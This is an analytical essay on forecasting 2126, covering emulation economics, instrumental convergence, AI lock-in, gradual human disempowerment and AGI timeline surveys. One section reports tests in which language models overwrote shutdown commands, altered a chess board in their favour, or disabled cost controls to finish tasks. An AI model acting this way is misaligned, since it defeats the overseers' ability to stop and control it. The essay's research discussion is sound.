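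Training adds little to this cost, because one em can learn the job before its owner copies it. If the training costs $500,000 and a million copies each work 1,000 hours, it adds a twentieth of a cent to the hourly cost. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson also included whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Without a rival, an outstanding em could charge more. Hanson estimates that with 1,000 scanned people competing, and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the hardware cost.

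The forecast that ems would live "near subsistence" is still imprecise. In a review, Bayesian Investor (2016) asks whether the phrase means 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence, which would make a large difference to an em's life.

Wages have risen since industrialisation partly because raising and training a worker takes about 20 years, so the number of workers has grown more slowly than output. Factories could make hardware for ems as fast as they make other machines. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall back to subsistence level, as they were for most people before the industrial era. An em would cost much less to support than a human, so humans could not live on an em's wage. They would have to retire and live on their investments, which would grow very quickly.

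Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could keep wages higher. A worldwide agreement to limit copying could do the same, but he thinks governments would need strong surveillance to enforce it. His wage forecast therefore depends on weak regulation as well as on the existence of ems.

He bases some of his other forecasts on physics. He expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed, so what feels like a tenth of a second to it lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time. Two ems can therefore talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other, because the signal has to go there and back. This is one reason he expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities.

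### A forecast that covers a year or two

Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month. He bases this partly on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves and partly on his earlier account of history as a series of stages, each growing faster than the last. In a talk about the book, he put the doubling times at about 250,000 years for foraging, 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry. He expects the em era to last only a year or two. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that something else may happen after that, "I know not what".

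The book is therefore unlikely to describe 2126. If an em era lasts two years and is equally likely to begin at any time in the next century, the chance that it covers a given day in 2126 is about 2 per cent. If it began in 2090, it would be over by 2092, although a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those two years as 2,000.

The wage argument could apply for longer. As long as owners can copy workers cheaply and must compete with one another, wages should stay close to the cost of a copy. Hanson expects the same pressure in the long run, because he thinks future individuals must eventually become "adaptive and poor" again.

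### Caplan's objections

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, made ten criticisms of the book in a review for Econlib (2016). The most damaging is of Hanson's frequent argument that ems would behave as people usually do because they are copies of people. Caplan replied that employers would copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint, so ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he thought at least 90 per cent of the book's details would then be wrong.

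Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that workers' habits have varied widely. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, yet we can still understand them by comparing them with people today. His reply is fair if ems are only somewhat more submissive than modern workers. But no employer in history could fill the whole workforce with copies of a few hundred people chosen from billions, as em employers could.

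Caplan also expected most ems to be slaves, because neither the public nor the law would regard them as human. He thought their owners would use pain to make them work. Hanson replied that threats of pain help only with routine physical labour. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he reports that he read the research on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to expect all ems to be slaves. Who is right would matter greatly to the ems, but the wage forecast does not depend on it, because a slave owner must also pay for hardware, and competition between owners would push the price of the work down to the same level.

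Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources. Hanson answered that people could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. His answer shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but not that the next jump would be so large. Wages could still fall to the cost of hardware even if the economy grew much more slowly.

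Hanson hopes that ems would leave people's property alone, because both groups would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan pointed out that ems would have many generations in which to change their minds. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single calendar year would be around 40 per cent. This figure implies about 100 generations of ems a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be 18 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen to people after the em era.

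### Language models came first

Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving plenty of work for ems. Language models cast doubt on that assumption. They learn mostly from text rather than a scanned brain, and they already do many kinds of mental work, whereas nobody has emulated a human brain. If they or their successors match people at most work before emulation is possible, ems may never be the best workers available. Some technologists raised this objection when the book came out, expecting AI to make emulations look slow and inefficient.

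The wage argument about emulations also applies to language models. They are expensive to train and cheap to copy, so competition should push the price of their work towards the cost of running them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar conclusion about human wages. Most economists are more optimistic because average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, though throughout that time there were still many tasks that only people could do.

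Hanson's forecasts from human nature are harder to carry over. He expects ems to be married and religious more often than people are today, and to retire after a few centuries of experience because their minds become inflexible. None of this follows for a language model. Wages may not apply either, since an owner need not pay software. That leaves only the forecast that mental work will be cheap, and we cannot infer from it what the machines will try to do.

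### What almost any goal requires

A spectator can predict that a strong chess program will win, but only by knowing its goal. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict behaviour without knowing the goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. They argued that very different final goals require many of the same intermediate steps. A machine trying to cure cancer and one trying to calculate digits of pi would both achieve more with extra computers and energy, and both would stop making progress if somebody switched them off.

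In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument, in which keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, there is a nine in ten chance that the top-ranked one requires staying on. If staying on leads to 99 possible outcomes, the chance is 99 per cent.

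However, developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. They can reward it for shutting down when somebody asks, although the training may not work as they intend. The share of possible goals that favour staying on is therefore not the probability that a real machine will resist shutdown.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and the strongest is that it will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine might likewise value power without being willing to do anything to get it.

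Thorstad also doubts that training errors will produce machines with such extreme goals. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would technically be misaligned, but not dangerous. When he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what people want, but a machine can understand a moral rule without following it.

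*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the claim that machines will resist shutdown. The usefulness of staying on does not show, without further premises, that a machine would cause a catastrophe to avoid being shut down.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much. We cannot always say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory and a newspaper give their owners different kinds of influence. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

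Competition could produce a similar result even if most machines did not seek power. Suppose machines that reinvest nearly everything own 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while everybody else's grows by 2 per cent. The machines would own half of all wealth after 61 years and about 95 per cent after a century. A forecaster who expects this needs to show only that some machines seek power and that nobody taxes, regulates or stops them, not that most goals lead to power-seeking.

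### What tests of current AI systems show

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems behave in these ways. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models were told to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly forbidden to do so. In another experiment, models playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play.

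In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make such tests more realistic. They cite a follow-up analysis which found that unclear instructions explained much of the shutdown result. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to save the results of a training run before a cost limit ended it. It could ask for an extension or disable the controls that would stop the run. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

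The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 per cent. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved procedure could not succeed, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so some of the 86 cases may not have broken any rule.

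These results show that some current models will break a rule when that is the only way to finish a task, but not that the models want power or survival for its own sake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make no claim about the cause. The large differences between models suggest that training matters a lot. But the thesis is mainly about machines far more capable than these, and Tarsney considers it strongest when near-absolute power is available, which is not true of any office task. The low rate is therefore only slightly reassuring about machines that might run much of the world in 2126.

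### How long a state of affairs lasts

A forecaster can also ignore motives and ask how long things of a given kind usually last. Christian Tarsney uses a simple model of this in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Suppose the world is in some state, such as having a certain constitution, and each year there is the same small chance r that something ends it. The chance that the state survives for t years is (1 − r)^t, which for small r is almost exactly

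e^(−rt).

| Chance of ending each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.69% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0135% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 87% |

The second row matches the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that humanity had a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century. The last row comes from Tarsney's main question, whether a donor does more good by reducing the risk of human extinction or by paying for vitamin supplements now. In one version of his model, reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value only if r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year. That result depends on benefits thousands of years away. For a forecast of 2126, it matters much more whether r is close to 1 per cent or to 0.1 per cent.

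History can help estimate r. If half of all comparable constitutions lasted 50 years, r is about 1.4 per cent, and a quarter should last a century. A constitution's age is also evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new constitution is equally likely to face a yearly risk of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. She should give it a 64 per cent chance of lasting a century. If it does, the lower risk becomes more likely, and its chance of lasting a second century rises to 75 per cent. The American constitution has lasted more than two centuries, so she should give it a higher probability of surviving until 2126 than one written last year.

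The model does not suit everything. Tarsney notes that the quality of a society's values might drift up and down at random, in which case no single event ends the old state. He also considers the sceptical view that only unimportant things last very long. For example, we can be fairly sure where a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will be in a million years, but its location would matter to hardly anyone.

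The largest problem for a century-long forecast is that a singularity could change r. If it sped up change, as Caplan's argument about em generations implies, old institutions would last for fewer calendar years. A singularity could also make new institutions far more durable.

### How AI could make institutions permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could greatly reduce the risks that usually end institutions. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Officials disobey, citizens rebel, and later generations reinterpret the founders' rules. Machines that do not age could enforce the rules without their goals changing, if their makers could make those goals reliable.

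Digital storage would protect the wording of an institution's rules. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of every bit and repairs any damage once a year by majority vote. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the year, the chance of losing a given bit is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 10¹⁷. Judges can still read the same text differently in a new situation, so the institution could also store an AI that understood the founders' intentions and consult a fresh copy of it whenever a dispute arose.

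Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could last for millions of years if it had enough power to defeat any challenge. They did not say that anyone would create one.

Lock-in would make the later world easier to predict, but mostly for people who already knew which institution had won. Suppose ten very different regimes are equally likely to take control in 2060, and the winner then has a 0.01 per cent chance of losing control each year. A forecaster in 2061 could give the winner a 99 per cent chance of still being in control in 2126, while a forecaster today can give each of the ten regimes only about a 10 per cent chance of being in control then.

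She can still make some useful forecasts. If nine of the ten regimes would ban private armies, she can put the chance of such a ban in 2126 at about 90 per cent. She can also predict that, in the respects the regime cares about, the world of 2126 will closely resemble that of 2100, even without knowing what either will be like.

### Whether competition would prevent lock-in

Hanson's picture of the future suggests the objection that competition should eventually remove an institution that refuses to change, because its refusal gives rivals an advantage. Even a small handicap compounds. If two powers start equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the first is 2.7 times as large after a century. At growth rates of 30 and 20 per cent, it is 55 times as large after 50 years.

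This objection is weakest if one power has no serious rivals. Rivals could also agree to stop competing, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the leading powers could use AI to enforce such an agreement. Even if competition continues, an institution can keep its goals while copying its rivals' methods. A government that wanted to preserve a religion for a million years would have good reason to adopt the best available factories and weapons. Rivals would defeat the government only if the religion itself prevented this, for instance by forbidding useful machines.

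New inventions could still upset the balance between powers until civilisation reached technological maturity, which may not happen by 2126. Lock-in is therefore easier to imagine under a single world power or a firm agreement than among many rivals. With many rivals, a forecaster could predict that the survivors would be good at competing, but could say much less about who they would be.

### How human influence could fade

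Competition between companies and governments could reduce human influence even if no machine ever tried to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Wages make up about 60 per cent of national income in the United States, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If machines did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people.

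The next step in the argument is that a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions falls behind competitors that use faster and cheaper machines instead. As people lose their wages, they have less to spend, so fewer companies try to please them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Voters could demand protection, but the richest companies could use their money to influence elections and public opinion.

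Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if human income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold, people's share of income falls to 3 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet even their basic needs, because machines outbid them for land and energy.

A forecast for 2126 should treat wealth and influence separately. National governments might still pass laws, and people might still vote, while machines made nearly all the decisions that mattered. A forecast that national governments will make most laws would then be true but misleading. The share of income that people receive, from work or property, would be better to forecast because readers could check it and learn more from it about who had influence.

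In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that such scenarios contain feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. He expects people to notice what is happening, form movements and fight back, as they have over earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that companies' growing wealth would weaken it. Jedlička gives no probability that resistance would succeed. His argument is a good reason to consider a wider range of outcomes, including reversals, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control.

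Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives. He calls this disruption a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If he is right, a forecaster cannot assume that a world without superhuman machines would continue present trends, because people might go to war or overthrow governments because they expect machines that are never built.

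## When a singularity might come, and how that weights a forecast for 2126

The weight a forecaster gives to a post-singularity 2126 depends partly on when machines more intelligent than people might arrive. Researchers have been predicting dates since the 1960s, and most of the dates that have passed were too early.

### Dates that have come due

I. J. Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and that forecast failed too.

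In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, because hardware had been improving steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. A forecaster can keep saying "in thirty years" without ever being proved wrong, so Vinge added outer limits of 2005 and 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the later limit is still about four years away.

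Hardware was a poor guide to timing even then. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a brain, while a minority thought existing computers might be ten billion times too weak. In a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser notes that Vinge later conceded that hardware would not be enough without a solution to the software problem.

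For about two decades, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. He expects the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The 2029 prediction is easier to check, because in 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in a long typed conversation by that year.

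This record looks worse than it is, because until the machines exist, a predicted date can be shown to be too early but not too late. Most of the chess programmers questioned in 1989 guessed too late, but nobody could have known that before 1997.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors had placed it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In the corrected data, people who worked on general AI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did.

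The cluster at 15 to 25 years remains after the correction, because it does not depend on dividing the predictors into groups. But Muehlhauser points out that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to publish a date, so the collection probably makes typical expectations look earlier than they were.

### Recent surveys and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked whether more than half of its panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

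The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80 per cent. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

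Metaculus uses a different test, in which a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on set examinations in many subjects and in programming. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the platform's users gave a 25 per cent chance that a system would pass by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was about 50 years away.

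AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 of the almost 20,000 researchers invited. They saw an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The answer to the same question was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

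When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because a surgeon's job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. The gap was even wider in the previous round, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 researchers gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

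The survey's designers do not know why the gap is so large. The gap matters a great deal for a forecast of 2126, because machines would have 84 years to change the world if 2042 is right, but only 28 if 2098 is.

The sample could bias the dates either way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found its names.

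Statistical choices also affect the dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, and that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose a researcher says 20 per cent within 20 years and 40 per cent within 50. A curve with a constant yearly chance gives 20 per cent within 20 years, 43 per cent within 50 and 67 per cent within a century. A curve that assumes a 50 per cent chance that the machines never come gives 20, 36 and 46 per cent. Both curves fit her answers about equally well, so the forecast for 2126 depends heavily on which one the analyst chooses.

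### The shift to 2027

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather use only automated researchers than the best human ones working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

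Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so an error in that evidence would shift several of the dates together.

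The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Soon afterwards, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, on the Croatian news site tportal, reported that the group expected superintelligence around 2034. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

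The dates move easily because they depend on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers now. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) takes the factor by which AI speeds them up, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates there that the factor is 2 now, that the doubling time is five months, and that AI could replace human programmers at a factor of 20. The result must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028. If the factor were only 1.04 now, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

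In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

| Source | What must happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would prefer automated researchers to the best human ones without AI | 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |
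| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes a set of conversation, robotics and examination tests | 2033 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |

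The disagreement between 2027 and 2034 hardly matters for a 2126 forecast, because either date leaves more than ninety years for the consequences. The surveys deserve some suspicion because their dates of 2042 and 2050 were 18 and 24 years away when researchers gave them, within the 15-to-25-year range that predictors have favored for decades.

### Reasons to doubt that it will come this century

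All five central estimates fall before 2126, most of them well before. Some researchers still expect a much longer wait. In a 2009 conversation, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him than several decades, although he knew of no reason in principle why machines could not surpass people. He said this long before today's language models, so his estimate does not take them into account.

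A more current doubt is that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70 per cent thought the same of superintelligence. If those researchers are right, extrapolating present trends will not give a date. But needing a breakthrough does not imply a long wait. Two thirds of the researchers polled thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and only 4 per cent thought nobody could build it.

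Current systems are also much better at some tasks than at others. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in early 2026 that this unevenness had led many people to push back their predicted dates, and that society's inertia would slow any transformation. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. A missing skill is therefore weak evidence of a long delay.

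Even if AGI arrives, rapid change may not follow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. It is hard to say which group to trust, because academics may be less familiar with the newest systems, while company staff have money and reputation invested in rapid progress.

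Finally, people might decide not to build such machines. A pause of five or ten years would make little difference to the world in 2126, but a worldwide ban that lasted the century would make a large one.

In 2013 Muehlhauser proposed that nobody should be 70 per cent confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70 per cent confident that it was more than 100 years away. The institute's panel would still satisfy both rules. The AI Futures forecasters almost certainly break the first, although they have much more evidence than anyone had in 2013.

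### Turning dates into weights

AGI could arrive without a singularity, so the forecaster has to multiply the chance of AGI by the chance that rapid change follows it. The institute's panel gives a rough idea of the second number. Its experts gave an average chance of 11 per cent that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, which was Vinge's comparison for the singularity. They also implied a chance of about 20 per cent that AGI would exist by 2039. The questions were different, but together the answers suggest that roughly half of the AGI outcomes would be a singularity.

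Applying that half to the panel's dates gives a 30 per cent chance of a singularity by 2065 and a further 10 per cent by 2100. If we ignore the years after 2100, the other 60 per cent is the chance of no singularity. We must also allow for a catastrophe that destroys civilisation, whether or not AI causes it. If we give that 10 per cent and reduce the other figures in proportion, the chances become 54 per cent for no singularity, 27 per cent for an early one (by 2065) and 9 per cent for a late one (between 2065 and 2100).

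With four worlds instead of two, the probability that a statement about 2126 is true is still the average of its probabilities in each world, weighted by how likely each world is. The table uses the earlier statement that national governments still make the laws most people live under. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and they assume that governments would be more likely to survive a late singularity than an early one, because it would have less time to replace them by 2126.

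| World | Chance that the statement is true | Sceptic's weights | Weights from the panel | Weights of someone who expects AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singularity | 90% | 80% | 54% | 10% |
| Singularity by 2065 | 10% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Singularity after 2065 | 40% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Result** | | **75%** | **55%** | **19%** |

These weights should change as evidence arrives, but a missed date should change them only modestly. If 2039 passes without AGI, the panel's chance of AGI before 2100 should fall only from 80 per cent to 75, because the panel put most of the probability on later years. Someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and 95 per cent by 2126 should still give it 90 per cent by 2126 if 2028 passes without it. Both calculations assume that the original probabilities were sensible, and a forecaster whose predicted dates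 keep passing without AGI should start to doubt that assumption.

### An "expected" economy that nobody expects

A weighted sum works well for a yes-or-no statement but can be very misleading for a quantity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster sees three possibilities for world output in 2126. She gives an 80 per cent chance to 7.2 times today's output, which is what 2 per cent annual growth produces, 10 per cent to a thousandfold increase after a singularity, and 10 per cent to a collapse to zero. The median is 7.2. The mean is

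0.8 × 7.2 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 106.

The mean forecast, 106 times today's output, does not match any of her three worlds. It is about fifteen times the output of the most likely world and about a ninth of the output after a singularity. She gives the singularity only a 10 per cent chance, but it accounts for 95 per cent of the mean. If she assumed that it raised output ten-thousandfold instead of a thousandfold, the mean would rise to about 1,000 while the median stayed at 7.2.

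The next table varies the weights and keeps the three levels of output the same.

| No singularity | Singularity | Collapse | Median | Mean | Chance that output exceeds today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 7.2 | 17 | 99% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 7.2 | 106 | 90% |
| 41% | 49% | 10% | 7.2 | 493 | 90% |
| 39% | 51% | 10% | 1,000 | 513 | 90% |
| 35% | 10% | 55% | 0 | 103 | 45% |

The median stays the same as the chance of a singularity rises from 1 to 49 per cent, then jumps to 1,000 when the chance passes 50 per cent. The mean rises steadily, but it is almost the same in the second and last rows, even though collapse is the most likely outcome in one and has only a 10 per cent chance in the other. The chance that the world will be richer than today depends only on the chance of collapse, so two forecasters who disagree completely about the singularity can still agree on it.

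The forecast also depends on when a singularity starts. If output grows by 2 per cent a year until 2116 and then by 30 per cent a year for the last decade, it will be 82 times as large in 2126 as it is today. If the forecaster in the first example gave this late singularity half of her 10 per cent probability, her mean forecast would fall from 106 times today's output to 60 times. At these growth rates, output can rise a thousandfold by 2126 only if the faster growth starts by about 2106.

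### Planning without choosing one future

A single story of 2126 can describe only one of these worlds. By the panel's weights, there is a 46 per cent chance that even the most likely one will not come about.

A conditional forecast avoids the choice by stating its assumption first, for example by estimating the size of the economy if nobody has built AGI by 2100. Readers who disagree about AGI can still use it. But planners often want to know what a policy would cause, and a conditional forecast does not necessarily show that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in standard conditional forecasts.

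A pause in AI development illustrates the flaw. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it is and 2 per cent if it is not. A pause would halve the risk in both cases. Suppose also that governments are 80 per cent likely to agree on a pause if AI is dangerous and 20 per cent likely if it is not. The correct conditional forecast is then a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe with a pause and 3.7 per cent without one. A minister who read only those two numbers would conclude that pausing is harmful, although it halves the risk.

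Planners can also test a policy against many futures without first agreeing how likely each one is. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is meant for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. They used a computer to generate many futures and looked for policies that did reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for one.

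Their test case was how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the twenty-first century. Policies fixed in advance did badly in many futures. A more flexible policy, which set environmental targets but relaxed them if they were too expensive, did well in far more futures.

One way to compare policies is by regret, or how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

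| Policy | Score without a singularity | Score with an early singularity | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything on an early singularity | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Assume there will be none | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Prepare somewhat now and review every five years | 80 | 65 | 15 |

The third policy has by far the smallest regret, though it is not the best in either world. It also has the highest average score whenever the chance of an early singularity is between about 15 and 73 per cent, so a government that accepted these scores would not need to settle whether the chance was 30 or 60 per cent. Mowshowitz gives similar advice about the AI Futures dates. He rejects both plans that would take too long if the machines arrived in 2027 and plans that would fail if they arrived later.

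The approach still depends on what the planners put into the model. If the equations contain no intelligence explosion, even a million simulated futures won't show how a policy performs in one. Planners can add such a world by hand, as in the table, but they must then guess how well each policy would do in it, and those guesses may be no more reliable than the probability estimates they were trying to avoid.
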